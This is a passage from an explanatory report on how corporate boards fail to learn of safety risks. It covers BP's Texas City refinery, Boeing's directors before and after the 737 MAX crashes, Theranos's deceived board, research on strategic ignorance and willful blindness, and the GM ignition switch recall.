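A good safety indicator should look different at a plant that is close to disaster. The week before the explosion, Texas City's injury rate looked excellent, while its leaks, overdue safety work and equipment condition all looked bad. But those figures are easy to pick out in hindsight. The panel found significant problems with process safety culture at all five of BP's American refineries, and only one of them exploded that March. A board can use bad figures to decide where to look, but not to predict which plant will fail.

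A board should see figures for each site separately. If four refineries have closed 95 percent of their safety actions and a fifth has closed only 60 percent, the average is 88 percent, which looks close enough to a target of 90. Actual differences between sites can be larger. By August 2004, Texas City accounted for more than 90 percent of BP's refining losses from process safety failures that year.

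Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the figures should also check them. Suppose a tenth of the actions a refinery reports as closed are incomplete. An auditor who picks 20 at random and inspects the equipment has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that is incomplete. This works only if the auditor chooses the sample and the board asks about the rest when it hears of one false closure.

Some evidence doesn't fit into an indicator. The Telos consultants said they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about catastrophe among the people "closest to the valve". Workers at a site that had just lost three people might be frightened whatever state the pipes were in, so a director couldn't treat their fear as a measurement of risk, but could have asked what exactly they were afraid of. Senior contractors had already given the consultants a list of hazards that the contractors said they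 would not find at other plants in the area.

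## No route to the board: Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes

BP's directors received safety reports that measured the wrong thing, but shareholders who sued Boeing's directors alleged that the board received no regular reports on airplane safety before a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. Much of the evidence about Boeing's board comes from that lawsuit, and the shareholders collected it to meet a particular legal test.

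### What Delaware law asks of directors

Boeing is a Delaware company, so Delaware's courts decide what its directors owe their shareholders. The duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company whose shareholders blamed its directors for not stopping employees from breaking the law. Chancellor William Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable only if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags.

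On both grounds, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, not just that they were careless. If the audit committee of the invented ammonia company put off the technician's message because nobody read it properly, its members would not be liable on this claim. They might be liable if they put it off knowing that they ought to act.

Delaware's oversight rule punishes only knowing failure, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it harder for directors to escape liability by arranging to hear nothing. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. Its board had left food safety to the managers, with no committee to handle it, no rule requiring managers to report on it, and no regular discussion of it in the minutes. Managers had seen warning signs but gave the board only favourable news. Delaware's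 Supreme Court held that directors must at least try to set up a board-level system for monitoring a risk that is "mission critical" to the company. Blue Bell's compliance with some food safety regulations did not count as such a system, because routine regulations are not usually aimed at the board.

The standard is still low. In *Boeing*, a law firm's summary of these cases, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues advise directors that their system need not be effective as long as it reflects a good faith effort to stay informed. They also explain that more of these suits now survive a motion to dismiss because shareholders have learned to use their right to inspect a company's records before they sue. Boeing had to hand over more than 630,000 pages.

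### MCAS

The 737 MAX was an older plane with larger engines, whose position on the wings tended to make the nose rise too far in flight. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor on the outside of the plane that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. It originally acted only if that angle was high and the plane was accelerating sharply upward or downward. In 2016 Boeing changed it to work at low speeds too, and after that a high reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. Lightning, ice or a bird could cause a false reading. MCAS would then force the nose down when nothing was wrong, and could do so again each time the pilots recovered.

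*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), the opinion that let the shareholders' suit proceed, describes several people at Boeing who knew parts of the danger. In 2013 engineers proposed a feature that could detect a false sensor signal, and managers rejected it because of its cost and the extra pilot training. In late 2015 an engineer asked whether the plane was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing's analysts concluded that a malfunction could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but they rated a dangerous failure as almost inconceivable because they assumed that pilots would respond within four.

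Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, texted a colleague in November 2016 that the MCAS software was "running rampant" in a simulator. He also urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) not to mention MCAS in its report on pilot training, and the final report in July 2017 left it out. The manuals for American airlines did not describe it either. In August 2017 Boeing learned that an alert meant to reveal a faulty sensor worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. The alert did not work on at least 80 percent of the planes Boeing delivered.

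### What the board heard before the first crash

The board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011. The directors asked about the schedule, the engine options and the penalties in customers' contracts. Three people who were at the meeting said no director asked how larger engines would affect safety. The board then gave the chief executive, James McNerney, authority to settle the design and build the plane without coming back to them.

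Boeing's board had five committees, and none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee was responsible for risk in general, but it never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the start of the plane's development and its grounding. Every year the directors received a list of Boeing's main risks from a company-wide review, and most of these concerned production and finance. A director who retired in 2011 said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. The shareholders pointed out that six American airlines had board-level safety committees or controls, though an airline is not an ideal comparison for a company that designs planes.

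Boeing's main internal process for reporting safety concerns was its Safety Review Board, which had no connection to the board of directors. Mid-level managers such as the chief pilot and the chief project engineer handled the reports, and no rule required them to pass any on to the directors.

Managers reported to the directors every month on the business and its competitors. When they discussed safety, they usually meant factory safety, including "Go for Zero", a programme to reduce workplace injuries. Like BP's injury rates, these discussions gave the directors very little information about the danger to the public.

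In July 2018, Boeing's test and evaluation department wrote to the company's executive leadership about "considerable pressure" from the 737 MAX production schedule. It warned that safety margins were eroding because the senior pilots who flew newly built planes had less experience on average than before. Boeing's director of employee relations forwarded the letter to Greg Hyslop, the chief engineer, who reported directly to the chief executive. The director described it as mainly a request for more pay and benefits. If Hyslop relied on that description, he would have mistaken a safety warning for a pay dispute and had little reason to raise it with anyone.

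That same summer a senior manager at the 737 factory warned the head of the 737 program that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane, and that he had seen the military shut down operations over less. The program head replied, "The military isn't a profit making organization." The manager retired soon afterwards.

Both warnings support the claim that employees' safety concerns had no route to the directors. But they were about tired workers and inexperienced pilots, not MCAS, so even reading them in full would not have told the directors that one faulty sensor could push the plane's nose down.

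### From Lion Air to Ethiopian Airlines

The table lists what the directors received or did in the 132 days between the crashes, according to Zurn's opinion. Dennis Muilenburg, who had succeeded McNerney, was both chief executive and chairman.

| Date | What the directors received or did |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashes |
| 5 November | Muilenburg's first message, half a page long: "We believe the 737 MAX fleet is safe" |
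| 13 November | His memo calls a newspaper report about MCAS "categorically false" |
| 23 November | A conference call that he had described as "optional", with no minutes |
| 16–17 December | First regular meeting: five minutes for eight "watch items", one of them 737 MAX delivery problems, and five for a legal memo that covered the crash |
| 16 January 2019 | His monthly report has a paragraph on the crash investigation |
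| 13 February | His monthly report does not mention the crash |
| 24–25 February | The board decides to delay any investigation of its own |
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes |

Muilenburg's memo of 13 November responded to a *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS. Arthur Collins, a director, had forwarded a summary of the news and said he was sure Muilenburg would brief the board. In the memo, Muilenburg blamed Lion Air's crew and did not explain that the system was vulnerable to a faulty sensor. The next day Kenneth Duberstein, a long-serving director, wrote to him, "Press is terrible."

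By then the FAA had calculated that, if Boeing did not correct the software, the planes already flying would have one fatal crash caused by MCAS every two to three years on average. Boeing's own analysis had produced a consistent estimate. If such crashes were equally likely at any time, the chance of another within 132 days was between 11 and 17 percent.

Nothing in the opinion suggests that the directors saw this estimate. Muilenburg's notes for the November call explained MCAS, so anyone who joined had probably heard of it by then. But the notes called the planned software change a "further safety enhancement", which suggests the plane was already safe, whereas the regulator had found the risk unacceptable without a change.

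The FAA had the estimate and did not ground the planes. On 7 November it ordered Boeing to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, and on 12 March, after the second crash, it still said that American flights would continue. A fully informed board might have deferred to the FAA, but it could also have asked what the instructions assumed about pilots' reactions. According to the opinion, the Ethiopian Airlines pilots followed Boeing's emergency procedures and still could not regain control.

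Three days after that crash, Muilenburg told the directors that he had added safety figures to his monthly report for the first time. They were lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses.

### What the directors disputed

At this stage of a case, a Delaware court accepts a complaint's specific allegations as true and decides whether they would support a claim, so Judge Morgan Zurn was not deciding what had happened. She also inferred that evidence in the directors' favour did not exist if Boeing had not produced it. Where the minutes did not mention a discussion of airplane safety, she therefore assumed there had been none.

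Three days after her ruling, the directors asked her to make clear that she had made no findings of fact. In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* (2021), they argued that emails could not show what directors and managers had told each other in person or by telephone. They said that information was slow to arrive because the plane had crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and that Muilenburg's first message was only the earliest contact in the record so far. They described the November conference call as a special meeting devoted entirely to the accident, and said the board had accepted the judgment of Boeing's engineers and the FAA that the plane was safe.

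Their point about missing evidence has some merit. Boeing redacted the entire legal memo that the board discussed for five minutes in December, so nobody outside knows what it said about Lion Air. But five minutes is little time to discuss a fatal crash, even if the memo was good.

The directors also objected to how Zurn had used an email of 15 March 2019, in which Collins proposed that the board spend a whole meeting on quality. Collins added that every board meeting had begun with product safety at Medtronic, a medical device company where he and David Calhoun, then Boeing's lead director, had served on the board. Zurn took this as evidence that directors knew what they should have been doing, but Collins had also written that he did not believe Boeing had a systemic quality problem. The directors warned that no one would dare suggest improvements after an accident if courts treated the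 suggestion as proof of bad faith. The worry seems fair, although the email does show that two directors had seen a better system and that Boeing's board had not copied it.

Boeing's own lawyer told Zurn that he did not think anything in the record suggested the board had been briefed on MCAS before the first crash. When she asked where the board had ever told managers to bring safety issues to it, he couldn't point to a written rule, and said managers had raised particular issues when they thought the board should hear about them. By his account, a warning reached the board only if a manager chose to send it.

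Boeing's directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, and Zurn approved the settlement in February 2022. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's transcript, *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), the shareholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, had wanted the directors' liability insurance, worth up to $550 million, to fund any settlement. He said a settlement that made individual directors pay was not plausible.

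Friedlander also conceded that it would have been very difficult to prove that the directors' bad faith before the Lion Air crash had led Boeing to build and sell a defective plane. He was more confident in the claim that they should have acted between the crashes. But damages for that period would have been far smaller than the $20 billion Boeing attributed to the grounding, because the company would have had to ground and repair the planes anyway.

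Boeing's officers, who had known the most, were also no longer defendants when the case settled. Zurn had dismissed the claims against them because the shareholders had not shown why the board could not decide for itself whether to sue.

### What executives below the board knew

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that warnings about MCAS had stopped well below the directors. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Yet Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for the 737 MAX, told the committee that he had approved the system without knowing that it relied on a single sensor.

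If Teal's account is right, the information stopped at a level below the person responsible for the plane's engineering. The committee's findings suggest that different specialists held different parts of the warning, whereas Zurn's opinion could give the impression that managers had all of it and only the final step to the board was missing. One group knew about the sensor and another about the pilot's reaction time, and the danger was clear only to someone who put the two together.

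The committee also obtained a November 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees whom the FAA had authorized to check the company's designs on its behalf. These employees were supposed to be an independent check, but Boeing paid their salaries. In the survey, 39 percent said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. If nearly a third of the checkers worry about reporting pressure, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the checking is sound, though the survey does not show that anyone approved an unsafe part.

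### Would a safety committee have learned of MCAS?

Boeing's board created a committee to review airplane safety in April 2019 and a permanent one that August. If it had created one in 2011, that committee would probably not have heard about MCAS in its routine work. Boeing had decided that the software was not "safety-critical", and its analysis rated a dangerous failure as almost inconceivable, so MCAS would have ranked low on any list of risks. A committee that relied on managers to choose its topics would have heard about battery fires and factory delays instead. It could have met every month and satisfied Delaware law without learning about the sensor.

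A committee that chose its own questions would have had a better chance of learning about MCAS, because federal investigators had already criticised Boeing for similar faults. In 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board told the company to change how it assessed the safety of new technology, after finding that Boeing had made unfounded claims about the batteries in its 787. It also partly blamed a fatal 777 crash in 2013 on inadequate manuals and training materials. Directors who followed up those findings could have asked which systems on the 737 MAX were new, what their safety assessments assumed about pilots, and whether the manuals described them, and honest answers would have led them to MCAS.

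These findings are easy to pick out in hindsight. In 2015 Boeing also faced thirteen pending or potential FAA enforcement cases, on matters from quality control to manufacturing errors, and a committee could have spent years on those. I think its chance of finding MCAS before October 2018 was well below 50%.

A standing committee would have had a much easier job after the Lion Air crash. By 13 November, at least one director had read that the plane had a system pilots knew nothing about. The committee could have called in the commercial division's heads of engineering and safety that week and asked them to estimate the risk. The board did not hear from either of them until April 2019. Muilenburg later said that Boeing would have grounded the planes after the first accident if it had known what it learned afterwards.

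Even with a route to the board, directors would have had to attend briefings to learn about safety risks. The committee that the board created in April 2019 held eighteen sessions to gather facts from experts inside and outside Boeing. Its chairman, the retired admiral Edmund Giambastiani, was the only director present at more than half of them.

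## When the chief executive is the source of false information: Theranos

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's directors relied mainly on their chief executive for information about the 737 MAX. Theranos's directors depended even more heavily on theirs, Elizabeth Holmes. At her trial, the former director James Mattis testified that she had informed him about the company's blood-testing devices. "I had no other source of information on it," he said, according to Good Morning America.

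### What the laboratory could do

Theranos claimed that its own small machines could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. In September 2013 it began selling tests to the public through Walgreens pharmacies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2018), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares, later sued Holmes. It alleged that Theranos offered more than 200 tests and, at its peak, ran them like this:

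| How Theranos ran the test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| On its own machine, the Edison | 12 |
| On other companies' machines, which it had modified to take fingertip samples | 50 to 60 |
| On ordinary laboratory machines, or at outside laboratories | More than 100 |

Theranos had meant to use a newer machine, the miniLab, but it wasn't ready for the launch, and the laboratory never ran a patient's sample on it. The Edison could perform only one type of test, on one sample at a time.

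Even those 12 tests were unreliable. Employees testified that the Edison consistently failed quality control checks, according to the appeal ruling reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix* (2026). They told Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, at the time, but the two dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the device. One patient testified that a Theranos test showed she had HIV and two later tests showed she did not.

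### What the directors heard

Mattis joined the board after he retired from the Marine Corps in 2013. He told the court, KEYT reported, that he was "not a medical person" and that Theranos had wanted his advice on building elite teams. He visited the company's headquarters that year and saw the Theranos analyzer. He did not see any of the commercial machines that ran most of the tests, according to MassDevice's summary of testimony by two former employees, Erika Cheung and Surekha Gangakhedkar.

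At Mattis's first board meeting, a slide about outside validation included a quotation, attributed to Johns Hopkins Medicine, that called the technology "novel and sound". Mattis found this persuasive. "So, it wasn't just Elizabeth talking about it," he testified, according to KRDO. "It was third parties, respected third parties."

The slide looked like independent evidence, but it came to him in a company presentation, and Holmes had misused other companies' names elsewhere. She admitted at trial that she had put the logos of Pfizer and two other drug companies on reports that praised the device. She had then described the reports to Walgreens as the drug companies' own validation. Representatives of the three companies testified that their companies had not validated the technology or approved the use of the logos.

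Dick Kovacevich wrote to Holmes and the whole board to ask whether the tests ran on the Edison, so every director knew of the question. Mattis and other directors learned in 2015 that Theranos used competitors' machines, according to Dark Daily. Mattis still thought the technology was sound at first. He began to lose faith when credible outside tests of it never started, and he left the board in 2016.

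### Deception and filtering

At Theranos, warnings about quality control reached Holmes, the chief executive, but she gave the board false information. This differs from cases in which managers filter a warning that senior leaders would have acted on had they received it in full.

A chief executive who withholds warnings changes which remedies work. At the 80 percent pass rate used earlier, 41 percent of warnings get through four levels, but none reach the board if the chief executive is the fifth level and passes on none. Training the four managers below her to report everything would raise the share that reaches her to 100 percent, but the board would still receive none. The hotline from the same example would still deliver half of all warnings to the board, regardless of what anyone in the hierarchy did.

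Better line reporting could even make things worse, because it shows a dishonest chief executive which employees have doubts.

Asking questions also helps less when the chief executive is the source of the false information. If a division head has shortened a report, the chief executive can ask for the full version and will probably get it. But when the general counsel of a grocery chain that planned to offer Theranos's tests asked about a rumour of technical problems, Holmes and Balwani assured him that there were none. According to the SEC, they added that their analyzer could run 90 percent of the tests doctors commonly ordered.

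From outside, it can be hard to tell a chief executive who is misinformed from one who is lying. Dennis Muilenburg may have believed his reassuring messages to Boeing's board, because his engineers may have reassured him. That explanation is hard to apply to the demonstrations at Theranos. Employees testified that the company put important guests, including investors, in a room with an Edison or a miniLab that appeared to be testing their blood. The device was running a "null protocol", which did nothing with the sample, while staff secretly tested some of the blood on other companies' machines.

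### Why the board could not correct the picture

Holmes had almost complete voting control. The SEC alleged that in early 2014 she persuaded the board and shareholders to create a new class of shares, with 100 votes each, for her alone. The shareholders had only a few days to consider the change. She then owned just over half of the shares and held more than 99 percent of the votes. Even if her stake had fallen to about 1 percent of the company, she would still have outvoted everyone else combined. Other technology founders, including Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, also keep control through shares with extra votes.

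A board normally gets answers from a chief executive partly because it can dismiss her. Theranos's directors could have voted to dismiss Holmes, but her voting control would have let her replace them. If she avoided a director's question, the director could do little to her except resign and say why. Directors could still ask questions, though, and Delaware law lets directors inspect their company's records.

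The directors also had few other people to ask. According to the SEC, Holmes and Balwani were Theranos's only senior executives from 2009, when Balwani joined, until he left in 2016. Holmes dealt with the board, while Balwani managed staff and operations. Most large companies have a finance chief or a general counsel who knows the business well and talks to directors regularly.

Few directors could have judged the science. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, they included the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz and the former senators Bill Frist and Sam Nunn. Frist had been a transplant surgeon, but none of the four had run a clinical laboratory. Specialists could detect problems without visiting Theranos. A Pfizer representative testified that Theranos had given oblique, deflective or evasive answers to technical questions, and the two companies had no meaningful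 dealings after 2008.

Theranos did not give investors audited accounts either. The SEC alleged that documents Theranos gave investors projected more than $100 million in revenue for 2014, and that actual revenue was little more than $100,000. Theranos sent the true figures to a firm it had hired to value its shares. An outside auditor would have needed to see invoices and bank records, which would have exposed the difference.

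Holmes had a strong reason to hide the company's finances. In November 2013, two months after the Walgreens launch, Balwani told her that Theranos was down to $15 million and was spending up to $2 million a week. That was enough for less than two months.

The company kept its use of outside machines secret even from its staff. In its separate complaint against Balwani, the SEC (2018) alleged that he told laboratory employees to enter the machines under code names so that other employees would not know about them. Holmes testified that the changes Theranos had made to the machines were trade secrets. Wanting to hide such changes from competitors doesn't justify hiding them from directors, who have a duty to keep the company's secrets.

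Former employees also faced legal pressure. Tyler Shultz, George Shultz's grandson, worked at Theranos in 2013 and 2014. He has said its lawyers later pressed him over his contact with a reporter, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Cheung, who worked in the laboratory at the same time, has said the company's lawyers sent her a letter threatening to sue. For a hotline to the directors to work, employees would also have had to overcome their fear of legal action.

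### Which channels worked

| Channel | What happened |
|---|---|
| Employees' reports to managers | Reached Holmes and Balwani, who dismissed them |
| A director's written question | Holmes avoided it |
| A director's site visit | He saw only the Theranos analyzer |
| Press articles, 2013–14 | Repeated the company's claims |
| A director's grandson | Reached George Shultz, who believed Holmes |
| Press investigation, October 2015 | Questioned the tests in public |
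| Federal inspection, late 2015 | Found a danger to patients |

The press repeated Theranos's false claims before exposing them. In June 2014, after extensive interviews with Holmes, *Fortune* reported that Theranos bought no analyzers from other companies. Holmes then included the article in the binders she sent to investors, where it looked like independent confirmation. In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reporter John Carreyrou instead talked to former employees, including Tyler Shultz.

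Similarly, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave an accurate warning to the person with the most reason to suppress it. In late 2013 and 2014, its officials told Holmes that Theranos needed the agency's approval for its analyzer and tests, but she went on telling investors that she was seeking approval voluntarily.

After Cheung complained in 2015 to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates clinical laboratories, the agency sent inspectors to Theranos without notice. Fortune (2016) reported that in January 2016 CMS told the company that failures in its blood testing put patients in "immediate jeopardy", and gave it ten days to show that it had removed the danger. The most serious problem was in hematology, the study of blood. Only 95 of more than 17,000 American laboratories had shortcomings in that category, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning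 letter'*. In March CMS rejected the company's evidence that it had corrected the problems, Dark Daily (2016) reported. Theranos closed its clinical laboratories that year.

By his own public account, Tyler Shultz wrote to Holmes in 2014 about quality control, received a scornful reply from Balwani and resigned. He says he then told his grandfather, the director George Shultz, who trusted Holmes's version. This is hard to reconcile with George Shultz's sworn statement that he hadn't known of anything to look into. If Tyler's account is right, a board member learned of the quality problems from a source independent of Holmes more than a year before the press reported them.

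### Did the directors choose to trust her?

One view is that the directors had warning signs and preferred to trust Holmes. These signs included the warning from Shultz's grandson and the reply that did not answer Kovacevich. The SEC also alleged that in June 2014 Holmes told a director she was thinking of ending the company's relationship with the grocery chain. That autumn she still described the relationship to investors as an important part of the business. The director may not have known what she was telling investors, but he had reason to ask why a large customer had lost interest.

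Mattis's admiration may also have made him less sceptical. He addressed Holmes as "young Elizabeth" in emails, according to Court TV's *Former US defense secretary testifies in Holmes fraud trial*, and told her in March 2013 that he believed strongly in what she had built.

The directors had some excuse, because the deception was elaborate enough to fool people with more reason to check. Walgreens had a large contract with Theranos, and its executives toured a room in the clinical laboratory and saw rows of miniLabs. According to the SEC, Holmes had ordered employees to put them there, although the machines were fit only for research.

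Holmes also told different people different things. She told investors that the military was using the device in Afghanistan and on medical helicopters. Mattis had commanded American forces in that region until 2013 and knew that the device had never reached the battlefield. He could have corrected the claim if she had made it in front of him.

The staged demonstrations explain well why directors believed Holmes in 2013, but they are a weaker excuse for what the directors did after a direct question about the machines went unanswered. A director could have asked for a list showing which machine ran each test and checked it with the laboratory's staff. Holmes could have falsified the list, but she would have needed several of the staff to go along with it.

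The criminal case against Elizabeth Holmes does not settle how to divide the fault between her and the board. Prosecutors charged her with defrauding investors and patients, so the jury did not have to decide whether she had deceived the board. Willful blindness concerns whether the law should treat a director who avoided finding out as if he had known.

### The legal outcome

In March 2018 Holmes settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its allegations. She agreed to give up her voting control, pay $500,000 and stay off the boards of public companies for ten years, according to RAPS (2018).

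Separate juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022. Holmes's jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges involving patients, while Balwani's jury convicted him of defrauding both investors and patients. Judge Edward Davila sentenced her to 11¼ years in prison and Balwani to nearly 13. In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Holmes* (2025) upheld the convictions, the sentences and an order to repay $452 million. The court refused to rehear the case that December.

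In March 2026 Davila cut Holmes's sentence by a year under a new rule for defendants who did not personally cause "substantial financial hardship". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026) reprints his reasons. Theranos investors had stated when they bought their shares that they could afford to lose everything, and prosecutors could not name one who had suffered hardship. Davila noted that Holmes still had not accepted responsibility.

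Holmes has also asked President Trump for early release. Her request was still pending in September 2026, when ABC News reported that she would move to a halfway house the following August (The Daily Beast, *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Early Prison Release After Trump Plea*). In October the Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal (Field, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*).

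## When leaders prefer not to know

Theranos's directors were uninformed largely because Holmes deceived them. Leaders can also keep themselves uninformed, because knowing about a hazard may oblige them to spend money, stop production or answer for it later. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a director avoided a report or never found time for it, since the minutes look the same in either case.

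### Ignorance, inattention and deniability

Strategic ignorance means avoiding information, or not seeking it, because having it would hurt one's interests or oblige one to act. The sociologist Linsey McGoey, who did much to popularise the term, uses it more broadly in *The Unknowers* (2019) to include exploiting or creating gaps in what other people know to escape blame.

Rational inattention, an idea the economist Christopher Sims developed around 2000, has a more innocent cause than strategic ignorance. People have limited attention, so they focus on what they expect to matter most. An executive who skips a forty-page audit for this reason would still want to know what it found and would read a one-page version, whereas a strategically ignorant executive would avoid even that.

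Plausible deniability concerns proof. Someone has it when nobody can show that she knew, whether or not she did.

Willful blindness is the legal doctrine that treats a person who deliberately avoided confirming a probable fact as having known it. In the leading American case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Hong Kong manufacturer Pentalpha copied everything but the look of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It copied a model sold in Hong Kong, which carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its fryer in the United States, but didn't tell him it was a copy. He failed to find SEB's patent, and when SEB sued, Pentalpha said it hadn't known about the patent.

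The Supreme Court ruled against Pentalpha. Under its opinion, which FindLaw reprints, willful blindness requires that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court could see no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

This standard for willful blindness is demanding. It excludes reckless people, who know of a substantial and unjustified risk, and negligent people, who should have known of one but didn't. The Court also rejected the lower court's test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", partly because it would apply to people who had made no effort to avoid the truth. A director who leaves a safety report unread is therefore not willfully blind just because he knows that refineries sometimes explode.

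The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the ruling could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that willful blindness is not knowledge and doubted that it is always as blameworthy. He suggested that the blame might depend on a person's reasons for not finding out. Some reasons are good, as when a chief executive refuses to learn who called the hotline about her so that nobody can accuse her of retaliating.

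### "Bring me solutions"

Many executives tell staff to bring problems only if they also bring solutions. Suppose the chief executive of the invented ammonia company has this rule. Whether it amounts to any of these four things depends on what else she does.

| What the chief executive does | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Adopts the rule because she can't read everything, but listens when someone reports a danger without a solution | Rational inattention |
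| Notices that the rule holds back hazards with no cheap solution, and keeps it because hearing of them would mean closing warehouses | Strategic ignorance |
| Thinks the detectors at all six sites are probably dead, and uses the rule to cut off a manager who starts to tell her | Probably willful blindness |
| Hears the whole story by telephone and asks that nobody write it down | Plausible deniability, since she knows |

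The rule does harm even when leaders adopt it with the best motives. Detert and Edmondson found that many employees already think they shouldn't raise a problem without a solution, and the rule reinforces that belief. It also blocks the warnings that most need to reach leaders, because the person who notices a hazard often lacks the authority to deal with it. The site manager in the example could replace his own detector but not the ones at five other warehouses.

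### Experiments on avoiding free information

Economists have tested whether people avoid information they could get for free. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) describes the standard experiment, in which one player chose between two options, each of which paid both the player and an anonymous stranger.

| Option | Chooser gets | Stranger gets, if interests conflict | Stranger gets, if interests agree |
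|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) summarises an experiment in which players chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, and their choice also affected how much a stranger received. When players knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, 74 percent gave up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more. Other players knew only that conflict and agreement were equally likely, and could click a button for free to find out which applied. Of these players, 44 percent didn't click, and 86 percent of those who didn't took the $6.

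Among players who clicked and found a conflict, only 25 percent took the $6. More generous players were probably more likely to look, so this does not show that looking makes people generous. The comparison with the group that had the information from the start is more reliable.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original paper, confirmed the result in a double-blind version, in which the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this kind, with 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. Forty percent of people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it.

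Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found rates of willful ignorance from 16 to 73 percent across 14 published studies. Time pressure increased the rate. In one study, the rate fell sharply when participants had to choose actively between looking and not looking, and fell further when they saw the information unless they opted out. A company could copy this default by putting overdue safety work on the first page of the board's papers instead of in an appendix.

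People sometimes avoid information for reasons other than protecting their image. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran the game with an added condition in which both payoffs went to other people. The chooser had nothing to gain and no selfishness to hide, so any remaining avoidance must have had another cause. Across four studies with 4,626 participants, they attributed at most 19 to 34 percent of the avoidance in the original game to people's concern for how they appeared to themselves or others. The rest may come from laziness, inattention, confusion or a dislike of bad news and hard choices. The published version (2023) drew on 6,421 participants and also found that concern for image mattered less than expected.

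If that share holds for the 40 percent in the meta-analysis, at most 8 to 14 percent of all participants avoided information to look better. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* reports another experiment with a consistent result, in which 22.52 percent of people stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake and 20.44 percent when it was not.

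These games show that many ordinary people will choose not to learn a fact they could easily learn, and that strangers do worse as a result. They can't show how often executives do this, because the players risked about a dollar, acted once, and had no duty toward the stranger. An executive may have a stronger reason to avoid the facts if her bonus or career is at stake, though she may also have to explain herself in court, which is a reason to find out. She also can't get the facts as easily as the players could, because her subordinates decide what to report to her.

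The effect may also depend on people thinking that the selfish choice is wrong. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* notes that people have less need of an excuse for taking bribes where doing so doesn't seriously violate a norm. Similarly, an executive who sincerely thinks that a rival's pipes are just as corroded may not need an excuse. Spiekermann suggests that some players may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when the harm is certain. *Columbia*'s managers took a similar view when they wanted proof that pictures were needed before they would ask for them.

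### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) sold millions of small cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, stalling the engine and cutting power to the airbags. The Washington Examiner's *Highlights from General Motors investigation* reported that many people at the company had known about problems with the switch for more than a decade before GM recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014. The newspaper linked the switches to at least 13 deaths, and GM's compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

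GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to determine why the recall took so long (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). He and his team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

In November 2004, GM engineers presented several solutions for the faulty ignition switch to two committees, and neither acted, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. GM had classed the resulting stalls as a customer convenience problem, so a repair had to justify its cost. For years, the engineers working on the problem did not realise that the fault also disabled the airbags.

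Staff described the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and then does nothing. Minutes of such a meeting would record that everyone agreed to act. Staff also described the "GM salute", crossing one's arms and pointing at other people. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* reports that Valukas found the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees" but could not work out who had made any decision.

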